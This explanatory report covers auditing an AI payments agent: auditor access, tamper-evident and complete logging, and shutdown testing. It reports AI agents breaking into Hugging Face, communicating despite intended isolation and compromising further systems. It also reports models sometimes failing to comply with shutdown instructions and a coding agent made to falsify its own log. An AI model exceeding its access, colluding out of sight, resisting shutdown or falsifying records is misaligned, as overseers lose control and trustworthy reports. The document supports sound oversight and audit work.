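The manufacturer trains no models, so its auditor could start with the bills from its AI suppliers. If a supplier charges for an account that isn't in the inventory, the manufacturer has to explain what uses it. The bank can list every credential that can make payments. Neither check would find a second agent that shares the payments agent's account, so the auditor should also ask the finance staff which tools they use.

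### Six days inside OpenAI

An investigation in the summer of 2026 shows how much the terms of access can affect the findings. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, to study how the agents had behaved.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

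OpenAI planned for the researchers to spend two days on site but invited them back twice, for a total of six days between 29 July and 16 August. It gave them a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including raw chains of thought. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

For the first two visits, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the data might be incomplete, OpenAI searched more broadly for agents that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. The researchers then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many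 transcripts had small gaps.

An auditor of the payments agent could use the same method. The auditor would draw 300 payments from the bank's list, rather than let the provider choose them, and ask the provider for the log for each one.

The researchers couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and said was unavailable to its own researchers too. They also had to request data rather than retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had used similar message boards in training since May and compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

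The agreed questions also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix the problem. The report could therefore describe the attack in detail, but it didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

Many transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers had AI agents do much of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages and made errors that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice.

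The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found no case of the model lying to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, while the private version contained more than a hundred. The researchers stated that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions other than what they had noted.

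The outside reviewers took no fee, but they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They acknowledged this affected some judgment calls during drafting, though they stood by their conclusions. An auditor with a legal or contractual right of access would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

METR wants investigators of serious incidents to have broader access, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

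### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise. These "embedded" evaluators could follow a model's development over months instead of reconstructing an incident afterwards.

Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess.

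By mid-October, Anthropic had also agreed to give six METR researchers employee-level access. Security specialists quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* welcomed the step, but Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." The six researchers would have to read as many documents as an employee does while designing their own tests. Smaller audits face the same limit, since access to 1.2 million tool calls is of little use without time and software to examine them.

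OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors. Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine human control, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

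OpenAI has given Transluce narrower access than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access in its six-week pilot is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six assessors inside OpenAI for four months. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat system. OpenAI replied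 that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Employees may hesitate to talk to the auditor even when the rules allow it. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, an engineer who has read about the case will probably be more careful in an interview. The manufacturer and the provider should therefore tell their staff in writing what they may discuss with the auditor, and the auditor should choose whom to interview.

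The blogger thezvi welcomes the pilots in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A yearly compliance audit is supposed to check this, so the pilots would be a poor substitute for one.

Two of the terms would still be worth copying. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told it. The payments agent's auditor could keep a similar list of requests and attach it to the report with almost no extra work.

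### Trade secrets, security, privacy and cost

Providers have good reasons to be cautious about giving auditors access. The instructions that make an agent good at reading invoices may be valuable to competitors, and an auditor who works for several providers could carry ideas from one to another. Companies considering a merger face the same problem. They often let a small "clean team" study sensitive files in an isolated environment and keep its members out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

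The auditor could read the provider's instructions on a monitored computer at the provider's office, without taking a copy. The auditor should keep its own plans and notes on a separate device so that the provider can't see which transactions interest the auditor.

Exceptions for trade secrets and security can become too broad. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". A provider could use similar wording to withhold almost any useful record. A better clause would require the provider to give a specific reason for withholding a record and offer another way to establish what it would have shown.

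Audits can create security risks, since logs may contain passwords and a new account gives attackers another way in. The provider can remove passwords from the export and give the auditor a read-only account that expires when the work ends. More advanced methods let an evaluator and a developer run tests together without revealing their material to each other. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such method, which uses secure hardware, but only on small systems that were not in production.

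Some of the manufacturer's suppliers are sole traders, so their names and bank details are personal data. Blacking out the account numbers would protect the suppliers but hide the most important sign of fraud, a changed account number. The auditor could instead have each account number replaced by a code, using the same code wherever the number appears, so that a change would still be visible. The bank should create the codes, because a dishonest employee at the manufacturer could give a fraudster's account the same code as the real supplier's.

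Cost is a stronger objection to deep access than to access in general. Ordinary software can compare 60,000 payments with their invoices fairly cheaply, while searching a model's internals takes scarce specialists. Staged access limits the cost because the auditor starts with exports and bank records, then asks for more where they don't match. The contract must grant the later stages in advance, or the provider could refuse them just when the auditor finds a mismatch. The auditor should also examine a few payments closely even if they look normal, so that nobody can pass by tidying only the first set of records.

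Auditors who leak secrets should be liable for damages and could lose their accreditation. But an auditor may be afraid to report a problem if the confidentiality clause is too broad. The clause should let the auditor inform the authorities of suspected crimes and tell the report's readers which requests the companies refused.

### When a company refuses access

Suppose the provider won't export its tool-call logs and offers a monthly summary instead. The auditor could respond in four steps:

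1. **Ask in writing.** Name the records, explain which test needs them and set a deadline, perhaps ten working days.
2. **Look for other evidence.** The bank's records show who received the money and when. Approval emails might show when staff agreed to a payment, if the manufacturer's own server keeps them.
3. **Escalate.** Take the matter to the manufacturer's board and then to an independent mediator. Brundage and colleagues recommend a fast process so that disputes don't delay the audit.
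4. **Limit the opinion.** Decide which conclusions depend on the missing records, and qualify the opinion or decline to give one.

In this case, the auditor might still be able to conclude that the agent paid the right suppliers, but without the logs or reliable emails, the auditor would have no basis for concluding that staff approved large payments in time.

Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite accounting standards such as ISA 705. Under that standard, however, an auditor who can't get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or gives none, and can give an adverse opinion only with evidence that something is materially wrong.

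The accounting approach seems fairer for most refusals, since a provider may be protecting another customer's data. A harsher inference makes sense if the provider promised the logs in its contract, rejects every secure way of showing them and gives no specific reason. The auditor should then treat the approval control as unproven and report the refusal prominently.

Either way, the manufacturer's bank may lower the agent's payment limit because of the provider's decision. The manufacturer's contract with the provider should therefore let it recover the cost of the failed audit and end the contract without penalty if the provider withholds records it had agreed to supply.

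## Checking that the logs are complete and unaltered

If the provider exports its tool-call logs, the auditor of the payments agent receives about 1.2 million entries for the year, all written by the provider's own software. An entry may lack the detail needed to judge a payment, someone may have changed it later, or the software may have failed to record an action. Log integrity means that nobody can alter or delete a recorded entry without detection. Log completeness means that the software recorded every action it should have. Cryptography helps greatly with integrity but very little with completeness, so the auditor has to test them separately.

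### What each entry must hold

*Auditable Agents* distinguishes between recording an action and recording enough to reconstruct it. If a log shows that the agent called the bank's payment interface at 14:02 but leaves out the amount and the account number, the auditor can't compare the payment with the 10,000-euro limit.

For a payment of 14,000 euros, a usable entry would look roughly like this:

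| Field | Example | What the auditor can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Payments agent, second copy | Which agent paid, if several share an account |
| Authority | The permission it used, and who granted it | Whether the agent had the right to pay at all |
| Tool call and arguments | Pay 14,000 euros to supplier 812, account ending 3391, for invoice 5520 | Whether the payment broke the limit or went to a new account |
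| Result | Accepted, with the bank's reference number | Whether the money left, and which bank record to compare |
| Time | 14:02:15, from a synchronised clock | Whether the approval came first |
| Approval | The clerk's name, the details she approved, 14:01:50 | Whether the right person agreed to this particular payment |
| Versions | Model, instructions and limit settings in force | Whether the agent that the auditor tests is the one that paid |

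*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarises compliance guidance with a similar list, which also includes the sensitivity of any data the agent read and the outcome of any policy check. Under the guidance, the software should also write each entry when the event happens, because an entry reconstructed at the end of a job can obscure what went wrong.

*Auditable Agents* includes a short proof that nobody can decide from a log whether an agent followed a rule if the rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries. For example, if the provider's software never stores approval times, an auditor can't tell from the log, however many entries it has, whether staff approved large payments before the money left.

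The log should also include failed attempts. If the bank's interface rejects an 18,000-euro payment for exceeding a limit and the agent then splits it in two, a log of successful payments would contain only two ordinary entries. The rejected attempt lets the auditor see that the agent got round the limit.

Auditors need to check the approval field with particular care, because an agent's software often records its own approvals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of a firm whose policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment before the agent emails a document outside the firm. For one email, the agent's log contains a user's confirmation from the chat window, but the firm's authorization server, a separate system that issues permissions, has no approval for that email. If the server's records are complete, the email broke the policy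 despite the user's confirmation.

The approval record for a payment has to include the amount and the account number, because a clerk's approval of invoice 5520 shouldn't count if the agent then pays it into a different account. Zhao points out that a draft internet standard on agents' identities lists seven minimum fields for an audit record but omits the arguments of the agent's action, such as the recipient, so a payments log could meet that minimum without showing who got the money.

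### How a log can reveal tampering

Tamper-evident logs rely on hash functions, which turn any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good function, such as the widely used SHA-256, nobody can in practice find a second text with the same fingerprint. A fingerprint stored next to each entry offers little protection by itself, because anyone who can edit the entry can also replace the fingerprint.

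A hash chain links the entries. Each fingerprint covers the entry itself, its sequence number and the previous fingerprint, as in the system described in *aiAuthZ* (2026):

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, i,\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the content of entry number $i$, $h_i$ is its fingerprint and $H$ is the hash function.

A toy version, which is easier to check by hand, multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the payment in euros and keeps the last three digits, starting from 0. The table below shows the chain for four payments, and its last column shows what happens if somebody later changes the second payment from 9,900 to 990 euros.

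| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,215 | 7 × 0 + 4,215 = 4,215 | 215 | 215 |
| 2 | 9,900 | 7 × 215 + 9,900 = 11,405 | 405 | 495 |
| 3 | 1,268 | 7 × 405 + 1,268 = 4,103 | 103 | 733 |
| 4 | 6,480 | 7 × 103 + 6,480 = 7,201 | 201 | 611 |

If the forger edits only the amount, the auditor recalculates entry 2, gets 495 and finds 405 in the log. Replacing 405 with 495 moves the mismatch to entry 3. The forger can remove every mismatch by recalculating the rest of the chain, which takes a computer a moment even for a million entries. The forged chain is then consistent, but it ends in 611 instead of 201. Only someone who had recorded 201 earlier and kept it out of the forger's reach would notice.

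(The toy function is far too weak for real use. Changing 9,900 to 2,900 would leave every fingerprint as it was.)

A forger could also delete entry 4, the last one. The remaining chain ends in 103 and passes every check, since the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screening system for AI-designed genomes in which the auditor detects such deletions by comparing the log with a final fingerprint and an entry count stored elsewhere.

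Several other techniques build on the chain:

- **Merkle trees.** The software hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint called the root covers the whole log. For 1.2 million entries this takes 21 rounds. The provider can then prove that one sampled entry belongs to the log by supplying about 21 fingerprints, without showing the auditor any other entry. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) gives Certificate Transparency, a public log of websites' security certificates, as an example.
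- **Signatures.** The provider signs the latest fingerprint with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The provider can't later deny having signed that version.
- **Outside witnesses.** At fixed intervals, the provider sends the latest fingerprint to somebody it doesn't control, such as the manufacturer's bank or a timestamping service. The witness never sees the entries.
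- **Attested hardware.** Some processors can run code in a protected area and sign a statement identifying that code. The auditor can check that the agreed logging software, and no altered copy of it, produced the entries.

Each technique still leaves somebody able to falsify the record:

| Protection | Who could still falsify the record unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary log | Anyone with write access, including the provider's administrators |
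| Hash chain or Merkle tree | Anyone who can recalculate it from the altered entry onwards |
| Signatures | Whoever holds the signing key, or has stolen it |
| Signatures and an outside witness | The provider, until it sends the next fingerprint; after that, only the provider and the witness together |
| All of these and attested hardware | Someone who has broken the hardware's protection, or who feeds false data to the approved software |

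*Auditable Agents* ranks signed logs highest on its four-level integrity scale because a third party can verify them without relying on the original system. That ranking is too high if the provider holds the key, since the provider can rewrite the log and sign it again. Readers must also trust the operator if the log stays within the operator's own systems, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* concludes. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require an outside witness before they give signed records a score of 2 for evidence.

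If the provider sends a fingerprint every hour, an administrator has up to an hour to rewrite entries before the next one. At the agent's peak rate, it makes 200 payments in that time. Sending a fingerprint every minute would reduce the number of exposed payments to three or four.

Delay is a weak objection to these measures. *Auditable Agents* reports tests in which checking each action in advance and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. An agent making 1.2 million tool calls a year would be delayed by roughly three hours in total.

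The provider can't apply any of these protections retroactively, though. Hashing last year's log today makes it possible to detect only changes made after today. A witness arranged now would raise the grade of the manufacturer's evidence only for later audits.

### Why an unaltered log can leave things out

Suppose the agent makes the same four payments, but the software never records the second one. The chain now has three entries, with the fingerprints 215, 773 and 891. Every link is correct, and a bank that received 891 as the final fingerprint would confirm it. The log is unaltered, but the payment of 9,900 euros is missing from it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder, lists completeness as an explicit non-goal because the recorder can protect only the events that reach it.

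In Zhao's email example, the agent's log is signed, its hash chain verifies, and it lists three external emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. Zhao doesn't choose among these explanations until another record shows who sent the email.

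Zhao also proves that better signatures can't help. A year in which the agent made only approved payments could leave exactly the same log as a year in which it also made an unapproved payment that the software didn't record. An auditor who reads only that log must reach the same conclusion about both years and so can't soundly confirm that staff approved every payment. Contradicting the claim is much easier, since one payment without an approval is enough, provided that the approval records are complete.

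In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and then made aider falsify its own log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs.

Logs can also have gaps without anyone being dishonest. SWE-agent, another coding tool, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, the tool rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs were missing replies for this reason, but they would have looked orderly and complete to a reader.

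Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues made small changes to 115 logs and asked AI models and human volunteers to tell them from unaltered logs. The model that best told them apart flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the unaltered ones. Another model flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the unaltered ones. The human volunteers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the unaltered ones.

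Checking the log against a second record worked far better. The researchers kept their own log outside the coding tools, covering everything that passed between tool and model and every process the tool started, and compared the two logs in both directions. In the cleanest test, for which they had fixed all the rules in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched logs. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations, but under the exceptions named beforehand it would also have flagged 37 of 115 untouched logs.

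These coding tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the percentages may not apply to a year of payments, though the principle should. Dai and colleagues checked sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could verify without trusting the software. The manufacturer should therefore assume its provider's log has the same weakness until the provider shows otherwise.

The source of the second record also matters. In one experiment, the software recorded a failed test as a pass in the log and sent the same false result to the model. The researchers' copy of the conversation with the model also contained the false result, and only their separate record of how the test process had ended showed the error. A record of what the agent's software sent to the model is therefore weaker evidence of a payment than a record from the bank that made the payment.

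A log entry can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander report figures from a company that recorded the contents of 3,413 public web addresses. The company had to exclude 82 of them because its software might have read only part of the page. For 74 of these, the software stopped reading at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its limit. A signed fingerprint of a partial reading is still valid, but it covers only the beginning of the page.

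The same company found 298 pages whose content had changed between visits. A check that compared only page lengths would have missed 294 of them, because their length had stayed the same. These figures come from web pages and don't measure how often agent logs have such gaps. But an agent's log could easily store only the first page of a scanned invoice, or only the number of lines in a supplier list.

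Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to include a statement of whether the software finished reading, what population the record comes from, and what it leaves out and why. Without this statement, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the part the software observed.

### Starting from the bank's records

The best second record for the payments agent is the bank's existing list of payments. The auditor should start from that list and look for each payment in the log, because an auditor who started from the log could confirm every entry and still miss a payment that the log left out.

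1. **Get the list from the bank.** It should cover every account and credential the agent could have used, and come directly from the bank. Check that the opening balance plus receipts minus payments equals the closing balance.
2. **Separate the agent's payments from people's.** The bank can do this if the agent has its own credential. If staff share it, the auditor faces the same puzzle as with Zhao's fourth email.
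3. **Match each payment to a log entry.** Compare the bank's reference number, the amount, the account and the time.
4. **Match in the other direction.** A log entry for a successful payment that the bank never made may be a software error or an invention.
5. **Explain every mismatch.** Group mismatches by cause, because forty gaps from one server failure mean something different from forty unrelated ones.

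If the provider exports the whole log, the auditor can use ordinary software to match all 60,000 payments and has no reason to sample. The auditor has to sample when the provider retrieves entries one by one, or when a person must read each entry.

The size of the sample depends on how rare a gap the auditor wants to catch. If a share $p$ of payments is missing from the log, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen payments are all in it is $(1-p)^n$. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one gap when 0.1% of payments are unlogged, the auditor sets this to 0.05 and solves for $n$:

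$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(0.999)} \approx 2{,}995$$

So the auditor needs to sample about 3,000 payments (more exactly, about 2,920, because the sample is drawn without repeats from a list of 60,000). A sample of 300 might be enough to test approvals, but it would have only a 26% chance of catching a gap this rare. At five minutes each, checking 3,000 payments would take 250 hours, so it is worth pressing the provider for a full export.

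Even a clean sample doesn't prove that the log is complete. It suggests that fewer than 60 payments are missing, but 50 missing payments of 10,000 euros each would total 500,000 euros.

The calculation also assumes a gap of at least 0.1%, which is reasonable for a software fault but not for theft. An employee who hides five payments of 9,900 euros takes 49,500 euros and leaves a gap of less than 0.01%. A random sample of 3,000 would have only about a 23% chance of including any of the five.

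Gaps that fall close together are easier to miss if the auditor saves time by checking whole days instead of sampling payments from across the year. Suppose somebody switches off logging for one Saturday night and 60 payments go unrecorded. A random sample of about 3,000 payments from the whole year still has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Checking every payment on 18 randomly chosen days also covers about 3,000 payments, but has only a 5% chance of including that Saturday.

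The sample also won't reveal missing entries if the provider learns which payments it includes and fills the gaps before exporting the log. The auditor should get the log, or at least its final fingerprint, before revealing the selection. A second sample should target payments that a thief would be likely to hide: those to recently changed accounts or new suppliers, those just below the limit, and those made at night or during a software update.

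Bank records are also limited, because most of the agent's tool calls don't appear in them. If the agent changes a supplier's account number in the accounting system on Monday and pays the supplier on Tuesday, the bank's records show only the payment.

Zhao recommends naming an independent record for every kind of consequential action. For account changes, that record could be the accounting system's change history, as long as the provider can't edit it. For other actions, it could be the AI company's copies of the calls to its model. Dai and colleagues retrieved one AI company's copies of 708 model calls, and all matched the researchers' own log exactly. The manufacturer would have to get such copies through its provider.

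### What the law and the standards require

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of the "automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on the market, and let deployers monitor how it operates.

The Act sets minimum log contents for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. According to VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, these logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 does not specify which events other high-risk systems must log.

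Article 19 requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws can set a different one.

None of the three articles requires logs to be tamper-evident. A provider could keep its logs in a database that its administrators can edit and still meet the wording on logging and retention. The draft internet standard that Zhao reviews requires tamper-evident audit records, but it has no legal force, and the standards planned under the US Stop Rogue AI Act would be largely voluntary.

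European and international bodies are writing standards to fill in the details. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, describes common logging capabilities, requirements and an information model. Smith (2026) reports in *Two standards, one architecture* that it had reached the final draft by June 2026. Zhao found it at stage 50.20, where the final ballot begins, from 28 August.

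The European standard, prEN 18229-1, is written for the AI Act and builds on the international one. The draft appears in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the European standards body CEN, and went out for comment on 28 May 2026. Zhao found it listed as "under approval" on 29 September. CEN plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first high-risk duties begin.

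If the EU then cites the standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports the approval of only one AI Act standard, in June 2026, and that standard concerns quality management.

The draft defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", which is much broader than what a hash chain can prove. A company that used the draft's wording to describe a log that is only tamper-evident would be claiming too much. The draft also bases the retention period on the possible harm. If that harm is irreversible, the company must keep its logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause, which may take far longer than six months.

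That rule wouldn't help the manufacturer much, even if it chose to follow the draft. "Harm" there means injury to people or interference with their fundamental rights, and a purely financial loss doesn't count. The manufacturer would still have to rely on its contract with the provider for the 18-month retention period.

### Logging and data protection

A full log of the payments agent contains the sole traders' bank details and the name of every clerk who approved a payment. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. People can also ask a company to erase their data in some circumstances. An auditor, however, wants detailed entries that nobody can delete, and removing one supplier's entry from a simple hash chain would look like tampering.

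A method called crypto-erasure avoids much of this conflict. In the system *aiAuthZ* describes, the software encrypts the sensitive content of each entry, and the chain covers only a fingerprint of that content. When the retention period ends, the software clears the encrypted content, keeps the rest of the entry, and records the erasure in the chain. An auditor can still verify the chain and see that the agent asked to pay and what the system decided, but nobody can read the erased details.

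A fingerprint can reveal personal data if the original data is easy to guess. Someone who has the manufacturer's list of 2,000 account numbers could hash each one and see which matches the fingerprint. Adding a long random number to the data before hashing prevents this, if the company keeps the number secret and deletes it along with the data. Until the company deletes both, the fingerprint may still count as personal data.

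The log can also store each invoice's number and a hash of the document instead of a full copy. The invoice stays in the accounting archive, where the manufacturer has to keep it for tax purposes. The auditor can hash the archived invoice and compare the result with the logged hash to check that the agent processed the same document.

*Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts log contents by default and lets the company disclose individual events. The auditor could then open only the 3,000 sampled entries. The auditor should choose the sample, because the company could leave out entries that reflect badly on it.

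Keeping a second record puts more personal data in more places. Zhao therefore suggests that it contain only the fields needed for the test, with limits on who can read it and for how long. The bank already holds this information for payments, but the manufacturer would have to create new records for other tool calls, and should do so only where a missing entry could hide real damage.

These limits also matter to clerks. An auditor can use approval times to see whether one person approved 300 payments in an afternoon with little review, but a manager could use the same times to track how fast each employee works. The manufacturer could give the auditor the individual times and give its managers only totals, unless an incident requires a closer look.

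If the account numbers are erased too early, an auditor cannot check whether the agent paid the right supplier, even if the chain still verifies. The manufacturer should therefore write down why it needs 18 months, erase the contents when that period ends, and make an exception only for payments still in dispute.

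## Testing human override and shutdown

A complete log shows only what the payments agent has already done, so the manufacturer's staff must also be able to stop the agent if it starts paying fraudsters. An override rejects, changes or reverses one of the agent's actions. A shutdown stops the agent, its copies, its sub-agents (other agents that it starts or instructs) and any actions still waiting to run.

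"Kill switch", a common name for human override and shutdown, covers at least five powers, and a company can have some of them without the others.

| Power | Example | What it doesn't solve |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting one action | A clerk refuses a 14,000-euro payment | The agent carries on and may split the payment in two |
| Pausing | A manager halts new work for an hour | The agent keeps its access, and payments already at the bank still go out |
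| Withdrawing credentials | The bank cancels the agent's access | The agent can still change supplier records or instruct another agent that can pay |
| Stopping every copy and sub-agent | The provider ends all the running processes | The bank may still carry out payments in its queue |
| Reversing earlier actions | The finance staff recall a payment or restore an old account number | The recipient may already have withdrawn the money |

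The auditor should find out who can stop the agent and who can cancel its credentials. The manufacturer may need the provider's help to stop every copy, because the provider hosts the agent. But the manufacturer can ask the bank to cancel the credentials without involving the provider or the agent.

In recent experiments, some AI models sometimes failed to comply with instructions to shut down. A stop function that only sends the agent a message is therefore too weak. Software the agent can't change should end its processes, and the bank should refuse instructions from the agent.

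### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build these measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

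- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 sets no time limit for the stop and doesn't mention sub-agents, credentials or queued actions. The power to reverse an output is also less useful with an agent than with a system that only makes recommendations. A bank employee can reverse a refusal of credit by approving the loan, but changing an agent's decision doesn't undo a payment it has already made.

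Official guidance hasn't filled these gaps. Nannini and colleagues found that by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published nothing specifically about agents. The draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, also covers human oversight.

The manufacturer's agent isn't high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to it. The manufacturer could still put the same powers into its contract with the provider, and add a time limit.

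### A shutdown test

The auditor can run most of the tests on the test copy, connected to a simulated bank that accepts instructions but moves no money. The tests should cover at least six conditions.

| Condition | How to create it | What might go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Stop the agent when it has no work, then send it an invoice | The agent starts up again and pays |
| Mid-payment | Stop it after it instructs the bank but before the bank replies | The agent pays the same invoice again after a restart |
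| Sub-agents running | Let it hand work to two other agents, then give the stop command | The other two keep paying |
| Actions queued with outside services | Schedule payments for the next day, then stop the agent | The bank makes the payments anyway |
| Control console down | Block the screen that staff normally use | Nobody knows another way to stop the agent |
| Usual operator absent | Raise the alarm on a Saturday night, with the usual operator unreachable | The deputy lacks the password or the authority |

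The main measurement is the time from the command to the last outside action:

$$T = t_{\text{last}} - t_{\text{command}}$$

An outside action is anything that changes something outside the agent's own software, such as a payment, an email or a new account number in the supplier list. The auditor should take the time of the last outside action, $t_{\text{last}}$, from the records of the bank and other outside systems, because the agent's own log may end before its actions do. The auditor should also check the bank's queue for pending payments, which could go out after the test has ended.

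The manufacturer needs to set a limit for $T$ before the test. Suppose it accepts a loss of up to 50,000 euros after the command. At its peak rate, the agent can make five payments of 10,000 euros in 90 seconds, so the limit is 90 seconds.

The test fails if:

- any outside action happens after the limit;
- a copy or sub-agent still has a working credential;
- the console shows the agent as stopped while it is still acting;
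- the agent restarts without a named person's approval;
- staff can't list the payments whose outcome is uncertain;
- staff can't stop the agent without the provider's help.

A simulated bank can't show how quickly the real one cancels credentials. At a quiet time, the agent could make a series of one-cent payments to an account the manufacturer owns while a manager calls the bank's emergency line and the auditor times how long the payments continue.

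### Stopping in a safe state

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can itself cause damage. If someone stops the payments agent before the bank confirms an 8,000-euro payment, the agent's records may still show the invoice as unpaid, and the agent may pay it again after a restart. If someone stops it while it is updating a supplier's bank details, it may have deleted the old account number but not yet saved the new one. The danger can be much greater in a chemical plant, where an agent that controls a cooling pump shouldn't switch off until a person or a backup system has taken over.

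Each kind of task needs a defined safe state, in which the system can wait without causing further harm until people take over. In the payments agent's safe state, no new payments go out, and staff have a list showing whether each payment that was in progress is paid, unpaid or uncertain.

Fairly ordinary software can do most of this. The agent's software can give each payment a unique reference and save the reference before contacting the bank. If the agent retries the payment after a restart, it uses the same reference, so the bank rejects the duplicate. When the agent changes a supplier's record, the software can keep the old version until it has saved the complete new one.

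But an orderly stop takes time. At its peak, the agent makes a payment every 18 seconds, so giving it 30 seconds to finish its work could let through one or two more payments. That may be acceptable after a software fault but not if a fraudster has taken control of the agent. The manufacturer therefore needs both an orderly stop, which blocks new payments and completes those already under way, and an emergency stop, which makes the bank refuse everything immediately and leaves staff to sort out the unfinished payments. The auditor should test both and ask staff when they would use each.

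Staff may also hesitate to stop the agent if they can't pay urgent invoices without it. The auditor could have them pay ten invoices by hand while the agent is off.

### What the numbers can show

If the agent keeps paying for 15 minutes at its peak rate, the cost can be high:

$$200 \times \frac{15}{60} = 50 \text{ payments}, \qquad 50 \times 10{,}000 = 500{,}000 \text{ euros}$$

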